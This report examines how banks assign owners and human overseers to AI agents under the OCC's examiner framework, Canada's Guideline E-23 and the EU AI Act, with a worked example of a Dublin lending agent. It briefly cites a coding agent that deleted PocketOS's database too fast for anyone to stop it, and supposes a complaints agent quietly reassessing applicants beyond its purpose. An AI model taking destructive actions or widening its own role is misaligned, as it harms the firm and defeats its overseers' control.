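### Accountable executives and use-case owners

The OCC's framework goes further on ownership than the April guidance. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank's board and senior management may identify "accountable executives and use-case owners" and assign responsibilities. They may support this with a complete inventory and someone authorized to approve a system at important stages of its life. The inventory may link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy, and the arrangements for monitoring it and continuing without it. Internal reports may also name the accountable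 owners.

The two levels resemble the British arrangement for models, but the OCC's framework carries no personal fines.

An owner here is responsible for a use case, meaning a business task such as making personal loans, so a bank would still need a separate owner for any agent that several departments share. The bank could give that agent its own inventory entry and list each department's use under it.

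The summary does not require a use-case owner to be an individual. A contributor to American Banker asks whether a bank could name, without making a phone call, who is accountable for each agent running in its critical processes ("not the committee, not the function, the human"). This is a good test, because a bank that has to ask around in a calm moment will also have to do so in an emergency. An OCC examiner could ask the same question, but a bank that answered "the AI committee" would not have broken any rule in the framework.

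### Approving an action or watching it

The framework separates two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. "Human-on-the-loop" means that someone with the "authority and practical ability to intervene", in Morrison Foerster's words, actively monitors the work. The choice between them may depend on the work's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume.

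Practical ability is the more demanding half of that phrase. The founder of PocketOS had the authority to stop his company's agent, but not the time. For monitoring to count as control, the time it takes to notice a problem plus the time it takes to respond must be shorter than the time until the action becomes irreversible:

time to notice + time to respond < time until irreversible

The monitoring works if the lending agent's payments leave the bank after 30 minutes, and the person on duty usually sees an alert within 10 minutes and can block a payment within 5. If the same person takes 40 minutes to reach a computer at night, the bank learns about a mistaken payment only after it has left.

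A bank can require an officer's approval for some loans and monitor the rest. Say the agent makes 100 loans a day worth $800,000, and the 20 largest account for $350,000 of that. At ten minutes each, approving every loan would take officers nearly 17 hours. Approving only the 20 largest would take three hours and 20 minutes and cover about 44% of the money. The other 80 would only be monitored. But this gives applicants for small loans less human attention, and a wrongful refusal may matter as much to them as to other applicants. The bank might therefore send some refusals to an officer as well.

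### Validation, rare failures and customers' own agents

Some principles of model risk management may still be useful for agents, but banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The flexibility on independence is surprising, because JPMorgan's traders were able to put pressure on the reviewers of their risk model. The OCC says that uses with greater consequences may warrant more independent validation. A sensible reading is that the analysts who built a memo-drafting tool can test it themselves, while someone outside the lending department tests an agent that pays out loans. A bank in a hurry could interpret the guidance more loosely and settle for less independent testing.

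On monitoring, Morrison Foerster's summary mentions both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An agent that handles 20,000 loans a year and avoids serious error in 99.95% of them has an excellent average but still makes ten serious errors. One of those could be sending a customer file to the wrong person, and an owner who receives only a monthly accuracy figure would never see it.

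The framework also covers other people's agents. A customer's AI agent may apply for loans, move money or dispute charges through the bank's website. The head of personal lending can't own such an agent or inspect its instructions, but the bank can make someone responsible for the website, with the power to slow down or block an agent that submits 500 applications overnight. Under the resilience pillar, a bank may plan for failures that involve these outside agents as well as its own.

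### A guide for examiners, with no duties for banks

The OCC says that none of this creates an expectation for banks. It does not expect a bank to use the document to assess its own AI or controls, and the document sets no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). That is why the law firm's summary so often says a bank "may" do something. Examiners should also adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity, so a community bank with one customer-service chatbot should face far fewer questions than a national bank with hundreds of agents.

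The framework will probably matter more than its legal status suggests. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Banks that can read their examiners' questions in advance also have good reason to prepare answers. The 2011 model risk guidance is a precedent, because banks had treated it as a rule for years before the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that it was one. The American Banker contributor points out that the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached that conclusion under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

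If an examiner finds that nobody owns the lending agent, and the bank tells her it sees no need for an owner, she can't criticize the bank for departing from the framework. As with the April guidance, she can criticize it only for unsafe or unlawful conduct. The bank may therefore face no penalty for lacking an owner until the agent has done some damage.

Bank examiners may have less room to act than before. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator is concerned that these policies could hamper the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

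### The request for information

The agencies don't appear to have published the request for information they promised in April. They have said it will cover generative and agentic systems, but not what they will ask. A request for information creates no duties, but agencies often use one to gather evidence before deciding whether to write rules.

The agencies could ask each bank how many of its agents can move money, how many of those have a named owner, and how long it took to stop one in the most recent test. According to a 2026 Deloitte report that the American Banker contributor cites, close to three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% have a mature way to govern them. "Mature" is a matter of opinion. Banks may be ahead of other companies, and regulators are in a position to find out whether they are.

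### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, covers AI in its general guideline on model risk, Guideline E-23. When the guideline takes effect in May 2027, OSFI will expect every model, including AI models, to have a recorded owner.

OSFI is less strict about who the owner is, though, since its definition allows "unit(s)" as well as individuals. A bank in Toronto could list "Personal Lending Operations" as the owner of its lending agent. OSFI still expects there to be an owner, whereas the OCC mentions accountable executives without expecting a bank to have any. The British rules for models are firmer both on having an owner and on who it can be. The European Union has gone further for some uses of AI by making human oversight a legal duty.

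One drawback of Canada's approach is that the agents banks run when OSFI's guideline takes effect will be at least a year newer than any OSFI could have examined before publishing it in 2025. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans to update it regularly. OSFI's requirement to record an owner should remain useful as agents change, because it doesn't depend on how they work. More technical parts of the guideline, such as those on explaining a model's results, may need revision sooner.

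### Flexible guidance or enforceable duties

Regulators argue for flexibility mainly because AI changes quickly. The people quoted by The Daily Record said that it is advancing far faster than agencies can learn about it and write rules, so formal guidance might soon be out of date. Strict rules can also discourage harmless uses. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk AI. Even the American Banker contributor who criticizes the April guidance accepts that the 2011 text did not fit large language models, and that uncertainty about how to apply it was slowing careful projects.

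Bowman left the question open in a May speech, saying that banks were relying on existing frameworks but that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future". Others think the existing tools are enough for now. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners can already use some of them to make sure AI systems operate safely.

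Critics object more to the lack of a new framework than to the removal of the old one. The American Banker contributor compares today's AI committees and lists of approved tools with the risk committee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Enron had the right structure on paper, but nobody in it effectively challenged the company's decisions. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that a group of state attorneys general asked Congress to step in, while federal agencies spent the year leaving agents out of their guidance.

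Banks have their own reason to be careful, as a defender of flexibility can point out, but that reason is to avoid losses to the bank. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and vendors commonly cap what they will pay, so a bank may have to bear nearly the whole loss from an agent's expensive mistake. But if the lending agent wrongly refuses 300 applicants who then borrow elsewhere at higher rates, the bank may never notice, and its shareholders lose very little.

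The argument from speed is strong for technical standards but much weaker for the duty to have an owner. An agency that had prescribed a particular test for AI models in 2023 would probably regret it now. Banks still use the owner role that supervisors described in 2011, after fifteen years of new models. Another contributor to American Banker thinks banks need flexibility but counts "know who is accountable" among the principles that still apply. Regulators could require a named person for every agent that can move money or write to customers, and let each bank choose its testing methods. They could exempt agents that only draft internal memos, which would address much of Bowman's concern.

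A bank can satisfy such a duty just by naming an owner, but Ivanti's survey of IT staff suggests that a name often isn't enough. An examiner would learn more by choosing three agents from the inventory, calling their owners without warning, and timing them as they try to stop the agents in a test system.

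## Human oversight by deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to assign people to oversee it. The OCC's framework contains no comparable legal duty. Judging whether a person can repay a loan is one of the high-risk uses, so the duty will cover many lending agents when it takes effect in December 2027. The overseers have some of a model owner's powers, but the bank remains responsible and does not have to make one person accountable for the agent.

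Some banks outside the EU will have the same duties, because the Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. It would probably apply to a New York bank whose agent approves loans for customers in Germany.

### Providers and deployers

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text of the Act. It defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a bank in Dublin buys a lending agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank would be both if its own engineers had built the agent.

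Providers have more to do. They must manage the risks of a high-risk system, document its design and put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A deployer's duties mostly concern how it uses the system. But under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
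- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. For example, if the vendor assessed the lending agent only for preparing offers and the Dublin bank then lets it approve loans and release the money, the bank may become the provider.

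A bank could also become a provider by instructing a general-purpose AI assistant to assess loan applicants. Whether it does depends partly on how the vendor advertises the assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats an assistant as high-risk from the start if the vendor presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The vendor would then already have a provider's duties. Banning credit decisions in the terms of service would not help a vendor whose website shows a bank approving loans with the product. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that such systems are high-risk, and warns that vendors may find it hard to escape.

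If the vendor clearly excludes lending in all its materials and the bank uses the assistant for loans anyway, the bank becomes the provider. Normally the vendor, as the original provider, must then share its documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. Under Article 25(2), it is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

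### Which lending agents are high-risk

Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses. One is evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, or establishing their credit scores. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on the list in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators are likely to start from them. Applied to agents that a bank might run, the draft gives these results:

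| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decides personal loans | Yes | Consumer credit is an essential service |
| Gives a loan officer a credit score for each applicant | Yes | The officer's involvement doesn't change the purpose |
| Sets interest rates using another system's score | No | Pricing alone is not on the list |
| Decides vacation loans only | No | The draft counts leisure and travel loans as non-essential |
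| Looks for forged payslips | No | Fraud detection is exempt if it is the main purpose |
| Watches existing borrowers for early signs of default | No | This is internal monitoring after the bank has lent |
| Handles complaints about refused loans | No | This is a separate stage, unless the agent reassesses the applicant |

A small difference in use can decide whether a system is high-risk. An agent that assesses an applicant for a €5,000 vacation loan may use the same data and method as one that assesses her for a €5,000 car loan. An agent that handles both is high-risk, and to keep a system off the high-risk list, the provider has to show that it is solely for non-essential loans. Similarly, DLA Piper notes that the models banks use to calculate their capital requirements are typically outside the list, unless the bank also uses the same system to score applicants.

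An agent on the Act's high-risk list stays there even if a bank adds a human reviewer, such as an officer who signs off at the end of the process. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it can't also be a reason to stop classifying them as high-risk. This partly answers Ben Green's objection that oversight gives cover to flawed systems.

A bank also can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent gathers documents, another estimates the risk of default, a third sets the interest rate and a fourth pays the borrower. Article 6(3) exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, so the document agent would probably be exempt if it worked alone and only sorted files. But where agents together serve a high-risk purpose, the Commission would classify them as one system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles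 people, such as one that predicts from someone's payment history whether they will repay.

The bank's inventory would have four entries for these agents, perhaps with four owners, while the Act would treat them as one system. The head of personal lending, who owns the whole process from application to payment, can best judge whether that system complies.

### The new dates

The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The rules for AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy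 Forum, sets out the full schedule.

Private companies may have longer to comply for their older systems. According to the Commission's draft, the Act covers a high-risk system that was in use before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could use the same model for predicting loan defaults for years without a significant design change. An agent is less likely to stay exempt, because vendors often replace the underlying AI model and banks add new tools. The draft doesn't explain which of these changes would be significant.

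### What an oversight person needs

The central duty for deployers is in the second paragraph of *Article 26* (European Commission), which requires them to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people the necessary support. A committee or another AI system cannot hold this role, though either could help the person who does.

Article 26 does not define these four conditions, but a bank might fail each of them in fairly obvious ways. A software engineer who knows how the lending agent works but cannot recognize a bad loan lacks competence. An experienced loan officer who has never learned that the agent misreads handwritten payslips lacks training. An officer lacks authority if they have to call a director before stopping the agent, and lacks support if they must also serve customers all day. The Commission plans further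 guidelines on deployers' duties, which may settle how much of each is enough.

Much also depends on the provider. Under Article 14, the provider must build and supply the system so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
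- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard alone, since a warning did not keep Skitka's students from following an automated aid when it was wrong. The stop button is more useful if the vendor has worked out what a safe state is. Before buying the agent, the Dublin bank should ask the vendor to demonstrate stopping it after it has recorded a loan contract but before it has paid the borrower.

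The July amendment weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For most employees, a bank could probably comply by running a sensible training program, even if some of them learned little. Anyone assigned to oversight, however, must still have the necessary competence and training under Article 26.

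### The lending agent, duty by duty

Suppose the Dublin bank's agent gathers payslips and bank statements, estimates the risk of default, and approves or refuses consumer loans of up to €20,000. The vendor designed it for this purpose and is the provider. The bank's head of personal lending owns the agent, and loan officers take turns overseeing it.

Under Article 27, the bank must assess the agent's likely impact on fundamental rights before using it for the first time. Most private companies are exempt, but deployers of credit-scoring systems are not. The bank has to describe its lending process, how long and how often it will use the agent, who is likely to be affected, and how the agent might harm them. It must also describe how people will oversee the agent and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how customers can complain. The bank then notifies the market surveillance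 authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The head of personal lending knows the process well enough to write most of this, but she wants the agent approved, so someone from compliance should write the part on harm.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions, which might say that an officer must check every loan above €10,000. If the lending department raises that threshold to €15,000 to save time, the bank breaches Article 26 even if no loan goes wrong. In bank model risk terms, this is misuse of a sound model. The owner is the right person to prevent it because she controls how her department works.

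**Input data.** To the extent that the bank controls the data going into the agent, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. Suppose the agent asks for three months of bank statements from a hotel worker who earns €3,000 a month from May to October and €1,000 a month for the rest of the year. If she applies in April, her statements show €1,000 a month, half her true average of €2,000. The bank can fix this by asking for 12 months. An agent complicates the duty because it can look for data itself. If it searches an applicant's social media, the bank can hardly claim to have no control over that data, since it could have blocked the search.

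The bank must monitor the agent as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority without undue delay. Suppose that, among applicants with similar finances, the agent refuses 300 of 1,000 people born abroad and 180 of 1,000 born in Ireland. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. The bank may not yet know the cause, but it has reason to suspect discrimination and should stop the agent while it investigates. An officer on duty can stop the agent but is unlikely to notice this pattern in the few dozen cases he sees in a shift, so the owner, or an analyst working for her, has to look at all the decisions together.

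The bank must immediately report a serious incident, first to the provider and then to any importer or distributor and the authority. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the agent would probably count. A single mistaken payment of €12,000 probably would not, although it would matter to the bank. Staff therefore need a list of examples in advance and one person who decides whether an incident is serious.

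The bank must keep any automatic agent logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for lending, because if a borrower stops paying after 14 months, the bank will want to know what information the agent had when it approved her loan. The technology department can store the logs, but the owner should decide how long to keep them, within the limits of data protection law.

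The bank must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system in their case, even if an officer makes the final decision. A clear sentence on the application form could do this. If the agent also affects employees, for instance by allocating cases to loan officers, the bank must tell them and their representatives before that use begins. The bank must also cooperate with the authorities when they take action over the agent.

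The bank, as deployer, can be fined for breaching Article 26. As adopted in 2024, Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. A person assigned to oversight who ignores the alerts may lose their job, but the Act has no equivalent of the British regime under which the PRA fined TSB's chief information officer.

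### The rule for financial institutions

Banks already have to monitor their risks under EU financial services law, so under Article 26(5) a bank that complies with that law's internal governance rules counts as having met the Act's monitoring duty. The Dublin bank therefore doesn't need a second monitoring department for its lending agent. It may also keep the agent's logs with the records that financial law already requires.

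The rule covers only "the monitoring obligation". Article 26(2) has no equivalent, so a bank with excellent governance must still assign competent people to oversee the agent. It must also inform applicants and assess the effects on their rights. Whether the monitoring obligation includes suspension and incident reports is less clear, because they appear in the same subparagraph. They are most naturally read as separate duties, and a bank would be unwise to rely on the paragraph structure to ignore them.

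The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common rules for banks, has matched the Act's high-risk requirements to banking and payments rules, including requirements for which the Act gives banks no special treatment. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the EBA set out the results in a letter of 21 November 2025, with an annex, to the two senior Commission officials responsible for financial services and digital policy.

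The EBA concentrated on creditworthiness and credit scoring. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, it found that three of the deployer's duties complement existing ones:

| Duty under the AI Act | Related duty for banks |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Identify, manage, monitor and report risks, under the Capital Requirements Directive |
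| Keep logs | Keep records, under the Capital Requirements Regulation and the payments directive PSD2 |
| Report serious incidents | Report major technology incidents, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) |

The overlap helps a bank reuse its staff and systems, but the duties are not interchangeable. If a data center fails and customers can't apply for loans for a day, the bank may have a major incident under DORA without any breach of their fundamental rights. An agent that discriminates against applicants could breach those rights without any IT failure that counts as a major incident under DORA. A single reporting team could handle both cases if it checks each incident against both sets of rules.

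Treating financial governance as sufficient monitoring could also leave unfair loan refusals undetected, because banks' risk reports are designed to find loans that lose money. A bank could control its credit risk well and still not know that it had reason to suspend the agent. The Dublin bank can avoid this by adding refusal rates and successful complaints to the reports it already produces.

### A model owner and an oversight person

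The two roles overlap, but bank supervisors wanted someone to answer for a model's use and performance, whereas European legislators wanted people who could protect the public while a system was running.

| | Model owner | Oversight person |
|---|---|---|
| What they answer for | The model's proper use and performance in the bank | The oversight the bank assigns to them, while the bank remains responsible under the Act |
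| Powers | Vary by bank. Under the 2011 US guidance, control staff had the authority to restrict a model | The authority needed for oversight, on a system designed to let them override or stop it |
| Independence | None required in most countries. The validator is independent | None required |
| Whether the bank must record a name | Canada expects a recorded owner, which can be a unit. Britain expects an individual | Article 26 contains no such requirement, but the role must go to human beings |
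| Who checks | Validators, internal auditors and bank supervisors | The bank, and the national authority that enforces the Act |

In practice, the authorities in the last row may be the same. *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, names the Central Bank of Ireland as the competent authority for financial firms in Ireland. The same supervisor could therefore ask the Dublin bank about both its models and its overseers. The bank should also expect to be asked who was overseeing the agent at a specific time, such as three o'clock on a particular Sunday morning. It would need a rota to answer, although Article 26 doesn't mention one.

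Bank practice would fill several gaps in the Act. A private deployer has no general duty to list its AI systems, yet it needs a list to work out which of them are high-risk. The EU's public database does not replace that list, because providers register their systems there. The vendor's lending agent might appear once, without the permissions that the Dublin bank gave it.

The Act also relies heavily on the provider to test the system. A conformity assessment cannot show how the agent will behave with a particular bank's customers, data and payment software. A bank would expect an important model to be fully validated before use. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the agent once it is in use, but does not require the deployer to carry out that validation first.

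Giving an agent one accountable owner helps when several people share the oversight. Suppose the agent leaves out nurses' night-shift pay, and five officers each override two of the resulting refusals a week. Each officer may think these are isolated mistakes. An owner who reads all the overrides would see ten similar errors a week and ask the vendor to fix the cause.

The Act adds safeguards that model owners often lack. Deployers must support their human overseers, a duty that would be hard to reconcile with having one executive oversee 400 systems. Bank guidance does not clearly forbid that arrangement. The Act's duty to suspend is stricter than the American approach to models, which lets a bank keep using a model with known weaknesses if it adds controls. The Act also protects people outside the bank, since the Dublin bank must consider how a wrongful refusal affects the applicant.

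The head of personal lending could hold most of the duties herself. She could make sure staff follow the instructions, choose the input data, approve the notices, set how long logs are kept, and decide whether to report an incident. Article 26 does not prevent an owner from also being an oversight person, since its third paragraph leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. In a small lender whose agent works only during office hours, one manager with a trained deputy might do both jobs. A large bank whose agent runs day and night needs a rota of oversight persons, and the head of lending could be responsible for their training.

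The agent's named owner should not be the only person to judge whether it is harming applicants. The Act does not require an independent overseer, but she has the same conflict of interest as any model owner in a business unit. The bank's validator could review both that judgment and any decision to restart the agent after a suspension.

### Criticism of the Act's fit with agents

The Act classifies AI mainly by its purpose, but how dangerous an agent is depends heavily on what it can do. An agent that freezes bank cards to stop fraud is outside the credit-scoring category, even if one bad update could leave thousands of customers unable to pay for food. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not have been high-risk either. The OCC's framework handles such cases better because it focuses on consequences.

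One reply is that the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaves many business losses to other laws. The Commission can also add uses to the list, but it must consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily someone can reverse the result. It could add the card-freezing agent's use, since access to essential private services is already a listed area. It cannot use this power to add a new area, so agents that maintain ordinary business software would be harder to include.

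Another objection is that oversight under Article 14 depends on a human having time to intervene, and nobody at PocketOS had time. However, the Act requires oversight measures to match a system's autonomy, and the provider can build some of them in. For a fast agent, this could mean holding each payment until a person has had a chance to look at it. It is less clear whether an automatic spending limit counts as human oversight, because a person chose the limit but nobody is watching when it takes effect. A bank should have the limit anyway, but should not rely on it as its only evidence of oversight.

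DLA Piper reports that financial firms also struggle to map their AI systems and identify the technical boundaries between them, and says they need more clarity about later modifications that could make an exempt system high-risk. The Commission's rule for linked agents closes a loophole, but it works best when somebody planned the links. Suppose the Dublin bank's complaints agent, which is not high-risk, starts calling the default model to reassess applicants who complain and recommend new decisions. Nobody intended the agent for that purpose, and its register entry still describes it as a complaints tool.

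The bank could argue that the agent's official purpose had not changed, but that argument would be weak once staff noticed the reassessments and started using them. It can prevent the problem by denying the complaints agent access to the default model until the agent's owner has requested it and someone has rechecked the classification. William Fry recommends that firms carefully define and document how they design and deploy their AI systems. For an agent, the record must include its permissions, because a new permission can change what the agent does before anyone updates its description.
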